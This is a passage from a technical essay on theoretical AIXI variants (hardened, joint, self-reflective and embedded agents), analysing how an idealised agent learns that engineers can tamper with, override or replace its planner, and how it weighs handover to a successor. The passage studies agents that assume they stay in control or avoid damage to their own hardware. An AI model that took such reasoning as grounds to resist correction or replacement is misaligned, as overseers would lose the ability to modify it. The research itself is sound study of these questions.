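The first equation rebuilds the action sequence step by step, and the second chooses the next action as if the agent had actually taken those actions. This multiplies the running time by roughly the number of past steps, but doesn't make the agent any harder to approximate in principle. Wyeth now calls the agent "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

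In the irradiated room, the recalculated record shows the right action at every step but a reward of 1 about half of the time. Hardened AIXI learns that the room gives an average reward of 0.5, so it works in the clean room.

The arm test shows the same difference. Suppose the engineers alter the order inside the planner, so that AIXI would have ordered "right" but the machine records "left" and the arm goes left. With the usual extension, all three warehouse hypotheses assign a probability of 0.9 to a left movement after a recorded "left", so the odds stay at 8 : 1 : 2. Hardened AIXI compares "right" with a left movement, so the odds become 0.8 : 0.9 : 1.8, as they did when the engineers rerouted the arm, and the value of $m$ falls from 71.8 to 38.6.

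### The equivalence theorem

The theorem about hardened AIXI compares two situations. In one, something corrupts the agent's actions before they reach the environment. In the other, ordinary AIXI works perfectly, and the same corruption is part of the environment's rules.

Let $f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})$ be the probability that action $a'_t$ takes effect when the policy has chosen $a_t$. The corrupted policy is

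$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid a'_{<t}a_t,e_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid a'_{<t}e_{<t})$$

For an environment $\mu$, the version with corruption built in is

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,e_{<i})$$

The theorem states that corrupted hardened AIXI in $\mu$ produces every sequence of percepts with the same probability as uncorrupted AIXI in $\mu_f$. The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward:

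$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}$$

The proof starts from the probability that the corrupted agent takes actions $a'_{1:t}$ and receives percepts $e_{1:t}$, which is the probability that $\mu$ gives to the percepts multiplied by one corrupted-policy factor per step. Hardened AIXI chooses $a^*_i$ with certainty, so the sum inside each factor has only one nonzero term, $f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a^*_i,e_{<i})$. Summing this probability over all possible $a'_{1:t}$ gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*$ as the chosen actions. Nothing in this argument is specific to AIXI, so a version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy that recalculates its past actions.

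Ignoring the real actions may lose no information, because the percepts may already reveal them. If the agent can identify each action from its reflection in a mirror, the two agents also match on every combined history of actions and percepts.

Several conditions limit what the result implies for a machine:

- The corruption changes only which action takes effect. The agent's memory of its percepts survives, and so does its ability to recalculate $a^*$ correctly.
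- AIXI can learn about the corruption only if $\mu_f$ is in its hypothesis class. This requires $f$ to be something a program can compute.
- The theorem compares hardened AIXI with ordinary AIXI in $\mu_f$, where ordinary AIXI may be just as ignorant.

The last condition matters for $m$. Suppose $f$ leaves actions alone until the agent takes $m$, and afterwards replaces each action with the one a successor $S$ chooses. Then $\mu_f$ is one of V_V's handover hypotheses. The theorem guarantees that hardened AIXI will do as well as AIXI would in a world with that rule. But AIXI in that world has never taken $m$ either, so it depends on its prior to predict the result.

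### From harmless tampering to destructive tampering

Hardened AIXI's advantage is that it can learn from small, reversible changes to its planner. Before giving the agent powerful tools, engineers could show it a lot of data about the outside world and tamper with its planner in ways that do no lasting harm. A hypothesis $\mu_f$ would gain weight if $\mu$ describes the physics of the world and $f$ applies the same physics to the agent's hardware. Under such a hypothesis, dropping an anvil on the hardware would interfere with every later action, possibly leaving the agent with zero reward forever. The agent would therefore avoid dropping one, although it still couldn't believe that the hardware computes its choices.

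This last step is informal because it assumes that short programs connect harmless tampering with destructive tampering. Suppose a program that already describes the world needs 40 more bits to apply its physics to the planner's hardware. A program could instead list what each kind of tampering does, using 15 bits per kind.

| Different kinds of tampering in the record | Length of the list | Length of the physical rule | Which has more weight |
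|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 bits | 40 bits | The list, by a factor of about 34 million |
| 3 | 45 bits | 40 bits | The physical rule, by a factor of 32 |
| 10 | 150 bits | 40 bits | The physical rule, by a factor of about $10^{33}$ |

Repeating one kind of tampering ten times leaves the list at 15 bits, so the engineers should vary the tampering. If the physical rule outweighs the list, a hypothesis that exempts $m$ from the rule needs an extra instruction, which reduces its weight to about a thousandth of the rule's if the instruction is 10 bits long. Before any tampering, AIXI's prior favoured "I stay in control" because the handover hypothesis needed an extra instruction. Varied tampering could reverse this, but not if the shortest physical rule covers only the mild changes that the engineers can undo.

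An agent that learns the physics of its own hardware might conclude that its choices have no effect, as in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. Hardened AIXI has some protection against this. When nobody interferes, the recalculated actions match the real ones exactly, whereas a physical model of the planner can only approximate them. If the physical model gives each real action a probability of 99%, its odds relative to a hypothesis that uses $a^*$ fall by a factor of about 23,000 after 1,000 actions. During tampering, the physical model predicts the actions better. The agent therefore comes to believe that its choices matter except when something overrides them. This argument is strongest for a planner close to ideal AIXI, because a program could predict a simple planner perfectly.

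Upgrades to an agent's computing power remain an unsolved problem. A real machine can only approximate AIXI's choices, and a machine with more computing power should approximate them better. After an upgrade, the machine might recalculate which actions it should have taken, find that many of its past actions were not the best ones, and treat those actions as corrupted. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. Nobody has proved that this happens, partly because the approximations may not improve steadily as computing power increases.

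Any evidence about the effects of an upgrade arrives only after the first one. Until then, the agent recalculates its past actions with the same computing power it used to choose them, so it finds no mistakes. Engineers could slow the planner down for a while and then restore it, which would let the agent compare its choices at two speeds. The agent would still have to extrapolate to predict what it would do at ten times its normal speed, and a slower mind would struggle to predict a faster one's choices. The agent may also be unable to learn that it is physical just by noticing that computers exist, without seeing anything interfere with its own actions.

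### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Joint AIXI uses a single distribution over actions and percepts, so both can change the weights of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter examined whether this prevents the agent from learning about its environment. They considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, because AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class.

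In about the simplest environment possible, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward, with no other observation. An earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane implies that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The total probability it gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards zero as the sequence continues. By comparison, if a 10-bit program describes the copying rule, AIXI's usual mixture gives the correct rewards a total probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the sequence is.

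The failure disappears if the probabilities for the next symbol always add up to one. Dividing each of them by their sum achieves this:

$$\hat\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x'\mid x_{<t})}$$

With this change, joint AIXI eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

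In the copying environment, the normalised probability of the correct reward approaches one, so the probability of the wrong reward must become negligible compared with that of the correct one. The probability that joint AIXI does not assign to the correct reward is therefore the semimeasure's missing probability. Martin and colleagues interpret this missing probability as the chance of death. On that interpretation, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in an environment that only copies its actions. Normalisation removes this expectation, but the agent can then represent a machine that stops for good only through hypotheses with blank percepts.

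Nobody knows how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions. It may never produce the sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that treats each joint hypothesis as an environment and updates its weight only on percepts. This mixture never falls below AIXI's usual one by more than a constant factor, so the failure comes from letting the actions change the weights.

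### Self-reflective AIXI

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines three of these ideas in self-reflective AIXI. The agent predicts actions and percepts with one distribution, uses a reflective oracle so that its own behaviour is among its hypotheses, and plans one step ahead as Self-AIXI does. Since it predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance, it doesn't assume that it will stay in control.

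It also handles corruption without recalculating its past. Wyeth shows that the agent's estimates of each action's value converge to the correct ones if an oracle machine can compute the environment, the policy and the corruption, and if the corruption always has some minimum chance of producing every action. The last condition ensures that the agent keeps seeing what every action does, including those it would avoid. This provides useful data about most actions, but if $m$ destroys the planner, a minimum chance of triggering it by accident at every step will eventually destroy the agent, as thorough exploration does in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

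When a fault swaps two commands, hardened AIXI learns to give the opposite command, so the intended movement occurs. Self-reflective AIXI treats its choice as the action that takes effect, so it keeps choosing the action it wants and gets the other one.

Wyeth shows that Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures and the single joint mixture agree up to a constant factor when they use the same reflective oracle. In the long run, such factors have little effect on predictions that the agent can test. But they may be the only reason that expectations differ about an action the agent has never taken.

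Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, meaning that its beliefs are close enough to the true environment combined with its own policy. He later added a note that the proof fails, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated. This underestimation is the sink-or-swim problem again. An agent that plans several steps ahead can avoid it, but only by assuming that it will carry out the plan itself.

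### Agents that predict whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also treats the agent as part of what it predicts. A "universe" is a hypothesis $\lambda$ that generates both actions and percepts. The agent's mixture of universes, $\rho$, provides a self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e\mid ha)$. The agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if the class of universes includes the one the agent lives in. The paper meets this condition with reflective oracles and also with a new construction, the "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

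The framework was designed for several agents that predict one another. A universe in which two agents run similar programs has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs. If one controller takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding an unrelated controller of the same length takes another 1,000, while adding a copy might take only 20. The prior therefore assigns higher probability to similar agents behaving similarly. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, an agent with this prior can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

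This changes what the agent can learn from the other warehouse robots. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input from outside, so they can describe AIXI's machine as exempt from physics without extra bits. A hypothesis that describes a whole universe must generate the agent's actions too. If one rule, "each robot follows the code in its memory", accounts for all the robots, it takes extra bits to describe a universe in which the agent's own robot is an exception. Seeing another robot receive the new program and follow it is then evidence that the agent's robot would do the same. Bensinger wanted an agent that could apply to itself what it sees happen to others, and this agent comes closer to that than AIXI does.

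Whether the agent uses that evidence well depends on how it plans. The paper's main decision rule, the "embedded best response", replaces the self-model with whichever policy earns the most under $\rho(e\mid ha)$. Conditioning on an action also changes the weights of the universes. Suppose the agent has just taken $m$, one step remains, and two universes are equally likely. In the first, a successor is in control and always goes left, which earns 0. In the second, the agent is still in control, and the self-model gives it a 90% chance of going right, which earns 1.

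| How the agent plans | Calculation | Value of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, with a matching handover hypothesis | Going right earns 0 or 1 with equal probability | 0.5 |
| Embedded best response | Going right rules out the successor, so it earns 1 | 1 |
| One step ahead, as in Self-AIXI | The self-model goes right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |

The correct value here is 0.5, because the agent will go right if it is still in control. The embedded best response gives 1 because it treats going right as evidence that no successor has taken over, and then plans to go right. Joint AIXI conditions on its actions in the same way and would make the same mistake. The paper acknowledges that its agent acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in, and presents this as an advantage when other agents resemble it. When the agent evaluates a code change, however, this way of reasoning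 can hide the possibility that it has lost control. The one-step planner comes close to the correct value and is wrong only because it assigns some probability to choosing badly.

The paper also includes planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead and then rely on the self-model. They can take a successor into account after those steps, but until then they plan as if they were still choosing the actions.

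Treating actions as evidence can also make dogmatic priors worse. Suppose an agent assigns 99% probability to a good universe, in which agents like it take $m$ with probability 0.01%, and 1% to a bad universe, in which they take $m$ with probability 1%. Taking $m$ would raise the probability of the bad universe to about 50%, so the agent may avoid $m$ even if $m$ has no effect. The paper proves that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the embedded best response.

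Like reflective AIXI, these agents are incomputable, and a practical approximation would probably exclude its own universe from its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open how much of the theory would still hold for such an approximation. It also lists the open problem of how an embedded agent can safely change its own decision algorithm or goals while remaining aligned with its earlier version's goals.
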